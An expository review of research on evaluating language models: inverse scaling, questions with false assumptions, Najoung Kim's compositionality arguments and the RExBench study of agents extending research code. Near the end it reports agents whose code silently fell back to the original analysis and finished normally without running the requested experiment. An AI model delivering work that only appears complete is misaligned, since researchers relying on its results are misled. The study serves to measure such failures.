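Neither paper discusses how much to trust a larger model, but some practical advice seems to follow. A developer should repeat an important test on each new model, whether the previous one passed or failed. An average over many tasks is not enough, because PaLM's average on the prize tasks recovered while its scores on several individual tasks did not. It also helps to know why a model failed. A score of 29% on NeQA could soon improve, since the model may only need to account for one word, whereas a score near 50% could mean that it lacks the knowledge as well.

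### Questions with false assumptions

Kim has described another failure that faded quickly, though perhaps not because models got larger. The question "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" presupposes that a linguist did. In the 2021 paper of that title, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues found that unverifiable presuppositions explained about 21% of the unanswerable questions in Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset. They also found that users preferred replies that pointed out the failed presupposition to the kind existing systems were designed to give.

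For a 2022 study, Kim and other colleagues collected questions of this kind from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Their dataset, (QA)², has 570 evaluation questions, half of which contain a false assumption, according to *PreWoMe* (2023), a paper on answering such questions. One example was "When did Marie Curie discover uranium?" ChatGPT answered 1898, the year Curie announced the discovery of radium. The chemist Martin Klaproth had discovered uranium more than a century earlier.

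Less than two years later, ChatGPT answered the question correctly and credited Klaproth. Kim told Corinne Steinbrenner in *Linguistics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview published by Boston University, that models had improved a lot in a short time. She speculated that developers had fine-tuned them on questions with false assumptions, paired with the kinds of answers people prefer.

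Kim's team then invented questions about specialized subjects, and the models again did poorly. When asked which scientist discovered that cats have seven blood types, ChatGPT named a Dr. Alfred J.E. Szerlip and described his work in New York in the 1960s. Cats have four blood types, according to the article, and no one of that name appears in the veterinary literature. Kim concluded that such problems were "not totally solved".

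This contrast resembles the one between "hedgehog" and "bahufowu" in the COGS experiments, though Kim does not compare them in the interview. Many people had typed the Curie question into Google, so later models may have seen it, or something similar, in training. The cat question was new, which makes it a better test of whether a model checks assumptions in general.

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that adding a step to check every question's assumptions can also hurt performance on general question answering when the checking is weak.

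### Inverse scaling since 2025

Several of the prize tasks have become easy for newer models. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues ran nine of the prize tasks on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini and o3, which can reason at length before answering. All three models scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. The experiment varied the amount of reasoning rather than model size. More reasoning mostly helped or made no difference, although Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on Memo Trap with extended reasoning.

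Gema and colleagues then designed new tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits it had. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. DeepSeek R1's fell from 70% to 30% with five distracting statements, but only when the researchers did not set the length of its reasoning. R1's result is weaker evidence that length causes errors, because a model may reason for longer on questions it is already likely to get wrong. Claude Opus 4 also got worse when the researchers set the length.

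In another version, the question resembled the famous birthday problem. It described a room in which two people probably share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often attempted the problem's complicated solution instead of answering "one". This error resembles completing a famous quote in Memo Trap, but here the models had more opportunity to go wrong because they could reason at length.

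In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) also attributes some failures of larger models to long answers. Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from ordinary benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than those with at least 70 billion. Hakim then gave these 115 problems to seven models and told them to keep their answers short. The four larger models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, and the gap between them and the three smaller models shrank by 67%. The larger models overtook the smaller ones on the mathematics and science problems from two of the five benchmarks.

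These gains are probably larger than most models would see. Hakim chose the larger models partly because they seemed prone to overthinking, and describes the 67% as an upper bound. Large models had also tended to fail these problems with the original prompt, so other changes to it might have helped too. Still, the result shows that a lower score doesn't always mean a larger model lacks the ability. It also qualifies the earlier finding that reasoning step by step helps, because reasoning can make a model notice the "not" in NeQA but can also introduce errors on an easy problem.

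Inverse scaling also occurs in models that process images, but it is uncommon. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, compared models of different sizes within four families on each category of question. The smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. This happened in only 9 of the 666 comparisons between the smallest and largest models in a family. Some of the 375 cases may be due to chance, since only about a third were statistically significant even before correcting for the number of comparisons. When a family showed inverse scaling, accuracy usually rose and fell several times instead of declining steadily. About a quarter of the cases remained when the models were asked to reason step by step.

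Forecasting may be a more serious exception. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models to forecast a range of values for quantities whose growth accelerates but may suddenly stop, such as cases in an epidemic. On simulated epidemics, models with higher general capability scores made worse forecasts (rank correlation -0.62). The more capable models recognized the accelerating growth and set the top of their range far too high. When growth was linear before a similar drop, they made better forecasts than less capable models (+0.61).

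The pattern also appeared in US measles records from 1928 to 1962, which Merrill and colleagues had not selected for sudden reversals. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead but worse 20 weeks ahead. Capability scores reflect more than size, so the researchers also compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each with and without training to follow instructions. Greater size and the additional training both made forecasts of simulated epidemics worse.

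The apparent trend depends on how the forecasts are scored. Suppose the question is whether there will be more than 5,000 cases, and there turn out to be 1,000. A model whose high estimate is 50,000 and one whose high estimate is 5 million may give the same probability and get the same score. Scoring the whole range of each forecast penalizes the second model far more. When Merrill and colleagues scored the same forecasts against a single threshold, the more capable models scored better.

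## From 2024: what evidence a capability claim needs

Scoring the same forecasts in two ways can reverse the apparent effect of capability, so a score alone doesn't establish what a model can do. Researchers also have to define the ability. Kim made this point in her 2024 GenBench workshop keynote on whether machines "understand". According to the workshop's *Programme*, she proposed three abilities that researchers can test: giving sentences adequate meanings, tracking entities, and drawing the right inferences from complex expressions. Each must extend to expressions the system has not seen.

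She set out the argument more fully in a May 2025 keynote at RepL4NLP, a workshop on how language systems represent their input. The slides, *What does it take to convince ourselves that a system is exhibiting compositionality?*, deal only with compositionality, but the reasoning applies to other abilities.

### Saying what the claim is

Linguists usually define compositionality as the principle that what a complex expression means depends only on what its parts mean and how syntax combines them. Kim points out that any Transformer satisfies this if you can freely choose what the terms refer to. The tokens can count as the parts, their embeddings as the meanings, and the rule about which tokens can influence which others as the syntax. The output is then a function of the parts' meanings and how they combine.

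Kim's slogan is "No commitments, no (meaningful) compositionality!" No system is compositional in general, and a claim of compositionality has content only once someone specifies the parts and the operations that combine them. Most people would object that embeddings aren't meanings, or that a proposed syntax isn't syntax, but they would then have to say what would count instead.

For the same reason, she rejects general-purpose tests of compositionality. One commonly tested property is systematicity. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tests it by asking whether a model extends an adjective from a noun to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant isn't a small animal. The answer a compositional system should give depends on how one analyzes "red" and "small".

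### Process, state and availability

Kim then separates two claims, using terms she adapts from the philosopher Ryan Nefdt. Process compositionality means that a system reaches its answer by putting meaningful parts together step by step. State compositionality means that the system's end state breaks down into meaningful parts.

A compositional process and compositional output can occur separately. A classifier that adds up the meanings of its input's parts and outputs 0 or 1 follows a compositional process, but neither 0 nor 1 has meaningful parts. Conversely, a lookup table could store the whole COGS formula for "A hedgehog ate the cake" and return it without assembling it from its parts.

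Only process compositionality lets us predict how a system will handle new cases. A system that works out 3 + (5 + 9) × 2 by adding 5 and 9, doubling the result and adding 3 should also be able to work out 3 + (5 + 9) × 4. If a system instead looks up 31 in a table that contains only that answer, we have no reason to expect it to produce 59 for the second expression.

Kim thinks a model should be able to compose an answer when it has no memorized answer to use, but she doesn't require it to do so every time. If a memorized answer is a good one, she sees nothing wrong with using it. People also retrieve common phrases such as "I don't know" whole from memory.

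This standard is sensible for a useful system, but it makes the claim harder to refute. A failure on one sentence shows at most that the model did not use the route for that sentence. Kim treats such a failure as conclusive for that example, which seems too strong. A person who knows how to do long multiplication can still make a mistake, and some of the COGS failures on deeper nesting came from the length of the formulas.

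In Kim's account, success is weaker evidence than failure. Many different procedures can give the same answers on any finite set of examples, so correct predictions about unseen cases are necessary for process compositionality but not sufficient. COGS and SLOG both test predictions about unseen cases. To strengthen such tests, Kim proposes building a working model of the most plausible rival explanation and checking whether it accounts for the behavior equally well.

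### Is a fake crowd a crowd?

Her main example comes from work with Hayley Ross and Kathryn Davidson of Harvard. A bored professor is a professor, but a fake professor is not. The adjective alone doesn't always determine whether the noun still applies, since a fake watch is usually still a watch. The answer can also depend on context. A fake crowd of paid actors is still a crowd, but a fake crowd of dummies on a film set probably isn't.

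Kim's stated commitments for this case are that an adjective acts as a function on the noun's meaning, that it mostly preserves that meaning instead of adding or deleting things at random, and that context can affect the result only in limited ways.

Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, used human judgments on 798 adjective-noun pairs. As a control, they used unusual combinations of ordinary words rather than made-up words. A search of C4, a large collection of web text, found no instance of 180 of the pairs. The models' developers had not disclosed their training data, so C4 is only a stand-in for it, and a model may still have seen some of these pairs.

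The first experiment presented each of 28 pairs in two short contexts, one in which the thing should count as an instance of the noun and one in which it shouldn't. Models chose among five answers from "Definitely not" to "Definitely yes". Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2 72B and Mixtral did about as well as people, and nearly every model did as well on pairs absent from C4 as on common ones. But only six of the 28 pairs were absent, so the result for absent pairs is based on just 12 questions.

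The second experiment used all 798 pairs without any context. People often disagree in this case, so Ross and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to the five answers with the proportions of people who chose them. The best model, Llama 3 70B, came reasonably close on 75.3% of the pairs. Whether a pair was common or rare made no detectable difference, which is better evidence of generalization than the results on the 12 questions.

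The model did badly on some pairs with unusual answers. People's ratings of whether a homemade cat is a cat ranged from "Definitely not" to "Probably yes", but Llama 3 was nearly certain that it is. When the model wrote 12 stories about a homemade cat and then judged each one, it described knitted and cardboard cats and came closer to the human ratings. But across all pairs, this method lowered the match with human ratings to 61.4%. On the question in the paper's title, most models answered "Definitely yes", while people tended to prefer "Probably yes".

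These mismatches don't necessarily show that a model failed to combine meanings. As Ross and colleagues acknowledge, it isn't clear that one model's probabilities should reproduce the spread of opinion in a population.

### Ruling out analogy

A model might get the right answers without combining meanings. Asked whether a counterfeit scarf is a scarf, it could recall that counterfeit watches are watches and counterfeit purses are purses, and answer by analogy. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2025) presents a program that does this. The program stores human ratings for 279 common adjective-noun pairs. For a new pair, it finds up to five similar ones and predicts the answer from their ratings.

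The program and Llama 3 matched the human ratings equally well overall, with an average divergence of 0.17 on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. But the program did this by looking up stored ratings. On the pairs absent from C4, its divergence rose to 0.25, while Llama 3's stayed at 0.17. The two also mostly succeeded and failed on different pairs, since the program's error on a pair explained only 12% of the variance in Llama 3's error on the same pair (the paper's conclusion gives 16%).

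Kim concludes that this rules out analogy as a core mechanism, though it does not show that composition is one. Ruling out analogy may go too far, because the program could draw on only 279 pairs, while Llama 3 was trained on far more text. An analogical system with a larger memory or a looser measure of similarity might predict Llama 3's answers better.

In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues asked 143 people to judge 96 of the pairs, using an analogy if they could think of one. Participants found an analogy for 56% of their responses, though some were loose, such as comparing "homemade lake" to "homemade cookies". Most of the ratings resembled those of people who hadn't been given this instruction. One exception was "homemade money", which people were far more likely to accept as money when they used analogies. This suggests that people don't normally judge it by analogy, but each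 pair received at most 12 ratings, and the change in ratings wasn't statistically significant for any single pair.

The evidence therefore takes much the same form for humans and models. Both generalize to new pairs, and analogy explains some but not all of their behavior. Kim remarks that people still seem more willing to conclude "it must be composition" about humans than about language models.

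Some difference in standards is reasonable because a language model has read far more text than any person, which makes memory a more plausible alternative explanation for its success. This justifies testing models more thoroughly for memorization, but it doesn't justify accepting weaker evidence about people.

### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic evidence could in principle settle questions about capability that behavioral evidence leaves open. Kim's example is a GRU, a small network, whose task is to copy a sequence such as *bcd*. It reads the sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each item.

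To do this, the hidden state must record which symbol is in which position. Simply adding the symbols' vectors won't work, because *bcd* and *dcb* would give the same total. In 1990 Smolensky proposed a solution called the tensor product representation. Each symbol has a vector, and so does each position. Multiplying every number in one by every number in the other gives a grid that stands for "*b* in first position", and adding the grids represents the whole sequence. If the GRU works this way, its hidden state *h* should develop as follows, where *r* stands for a position and ⊗ for this multiplication:

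`h1 = b ⊗ r1`

`h2 = h1 + c ⊗ r2`

`h3 = h2 + d ⊗ r3`

Under this hypothesis, each hidden state should break down into symbols and positions, and at each step the network needs some way to work out the next position from the previous hidden state.

Kim reports that one of the GRU's weight matrices does this second job, but in a way that depends on the particular combinations of symbol and position that occurred in training. A general mechanism would register only that the first two positions are full and move on to the third. If *c* never appeared second in training, the network has no reliable way to get from "*c* in second position" to the third. Copying should therefore fail when symbols appear in positions they never occupied in training, and tests of the network's behavior confirmed this. The failure resembles the one in COGS, where networks couldn't use "hedgehog" in a new role, but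 here the cause is visible in the weights.

Kim described this in 2025 as work in progress with Aditya Yedetore. It doesn't appear to have been published as a paper. As of August 2026, the ACL Anthology, the field's main research archive, listed no such paper under her name. *Implicit mechanisms for symbol manipulation in RNNs*, an undated poster by Yedetore and Kim, gives the equations and reports that tensor products approximate the hidden states almost perfectly, but it doesn't mention the failure on unseen positions.

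McCoy, Soulos and colleagues have since applied a related method to much larger models. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), they fitted tensor products to the internal representations of seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. Replacing the original representations with the fitted ones changed the models' behavior little. They could also edit the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

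The fitted equation also worked for new combinations of words and roles. McCoy and colleagues fitted it without any sentence that had "scientist" as the subject, and it still predicted how the model would represent such a sentence. The model's pretraining data surely included "scientist" as a subject, so this result shows that its representations are systematic but doesn't show that it can use a word in a role that the word never had in training. In Kim's terms, the result is stronger evidence for state compositionality than for process compositionality, because the equation describes the representations and not the steps that produce them.

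Internal evidence can also conflict with behavior. Dhar and colleagues compared the two in 12 versions of four model families. Simple classifiers recovered information about adjective-noun meanings from the models' internal states consistently above chance. Yet the models' answers were often poor, and larger or instruction-trained versions often did worse. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't show whether a model uses the information the classifiers find.

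The poor answers are also hard to interpret. On the systematicity test, five of the 12 versions scored exactly 33.33, which is what a model would get by always giving the same answer if both answers were equally common. Such a model may not have been responding to the question at all.

Kim has also worked on how the field judges evidence from inside models. She helped organize BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, and edited its proceedings in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In 2025 she and the other organizers ran a shared task with two tracks. The first compared methods for finding the parts of a network responsible for a behavior, and the second compared methods for finding where a network stores a particular variable. According to the abstract in the ACL Anthology, three teams entered eight methods in the first track, and one team entered two in the second. Both tracks produced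 significant gains, but there were too few entries to show which approach is best in general. As of April, the organizer list for the 2026 workshop does not include Kim.

### Can agents extend a research paper?

Edwards, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RExBench*, apply similar care to a practical claim, that AI agents can carry out AI research. Kim is a senior author of the study, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026. An agent receives a published paper, its code and an expert's description of a new experiment, and must change the code to run that experiment. There are 12 tasks, including extensions of COGS, the boxes task and *Reasoning or Reciting?*

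The agent succeeds if its code produces the same numbers as an expert's, or numbers within a narrow range when results vary from run to run. To keep the answers out of training data, Edwards and colleagues chose extensions that, as far as they knew, nobody had published for that code. They stored their solutions in private repositories and avoided GitHub because developers have trained models on its contents.

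They tested 12 agents by running six models in each of two agent frameworks, aider and OpenHands. The models date from late 2024 to August 2025. The best agent succeeded 33% of the time, or 43% with hints. The April 2026 version of the paper adds results for Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives the percentage of successful runs for the four strongest models, all with OpenHands.

| Model | Released | No hints | Hints on where to look | Step-by-step hints |
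|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 27 | 40 | 35 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | May 2025 | 33 | 43 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 27 | 37 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 42 | 62 | 50 |

More detailed hints didn't always help, perhaps because they committed the model to a solution it found harder to write. The averages also conceal large differences between tasks. Opus 4.5 completed the COGS extension in all five attempts without hints, but no agent ever completed the one based on *Reasoning or Reciting?*

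Edwards and colleagues did not let the agents run Python, which probably lowered the scores considerably because the agents couldn't test their own work. Many attempts failed because of missing files or invalid values, which a single test run might have revealed. The scores therefore measure how well agents write code without running it, which is not how people normally use coding agents.

Silent failures, the mistakes that produced no error message, are more worrying than the crashes. In one task, two agents misused software that analyzes sentence structure. Their code caught the error and went back to the original paper's analysis, so the program finished normally without having run the new experiment. Edwards and colleagues counted 6 silent failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 24 for Claude 4 Sonnet. The number rose partly because the newer model's code crashed less often. With Opus 4.5,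 about a third of the runs without hints still finished normally and gave the wrong result.

The newest model in the table is about a year old, and Edwards and colleagues expected rapid improvement. They cautioned that a high score on RExBench would be necessary but not sufficient evidence that an agent can produce reliable research code. Kim places the same limit on behavioral tests of compositionality.

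In the abstract of her May 2026 talk at Stanford, Kim says that AI systems show great potential to speed up the implementation of computational experiments. But she urges caution about full automation, especially when the conclusions depend on controlled comparisons rather than on improving a metric. The silent failures in RExBench suggest why. If an agent is trying to raise a score and its change has no effect, the unchanged score shows that the attempt failed. In a controlled experiment, a change that never took effect can look like evidence that the factor makes no difference.
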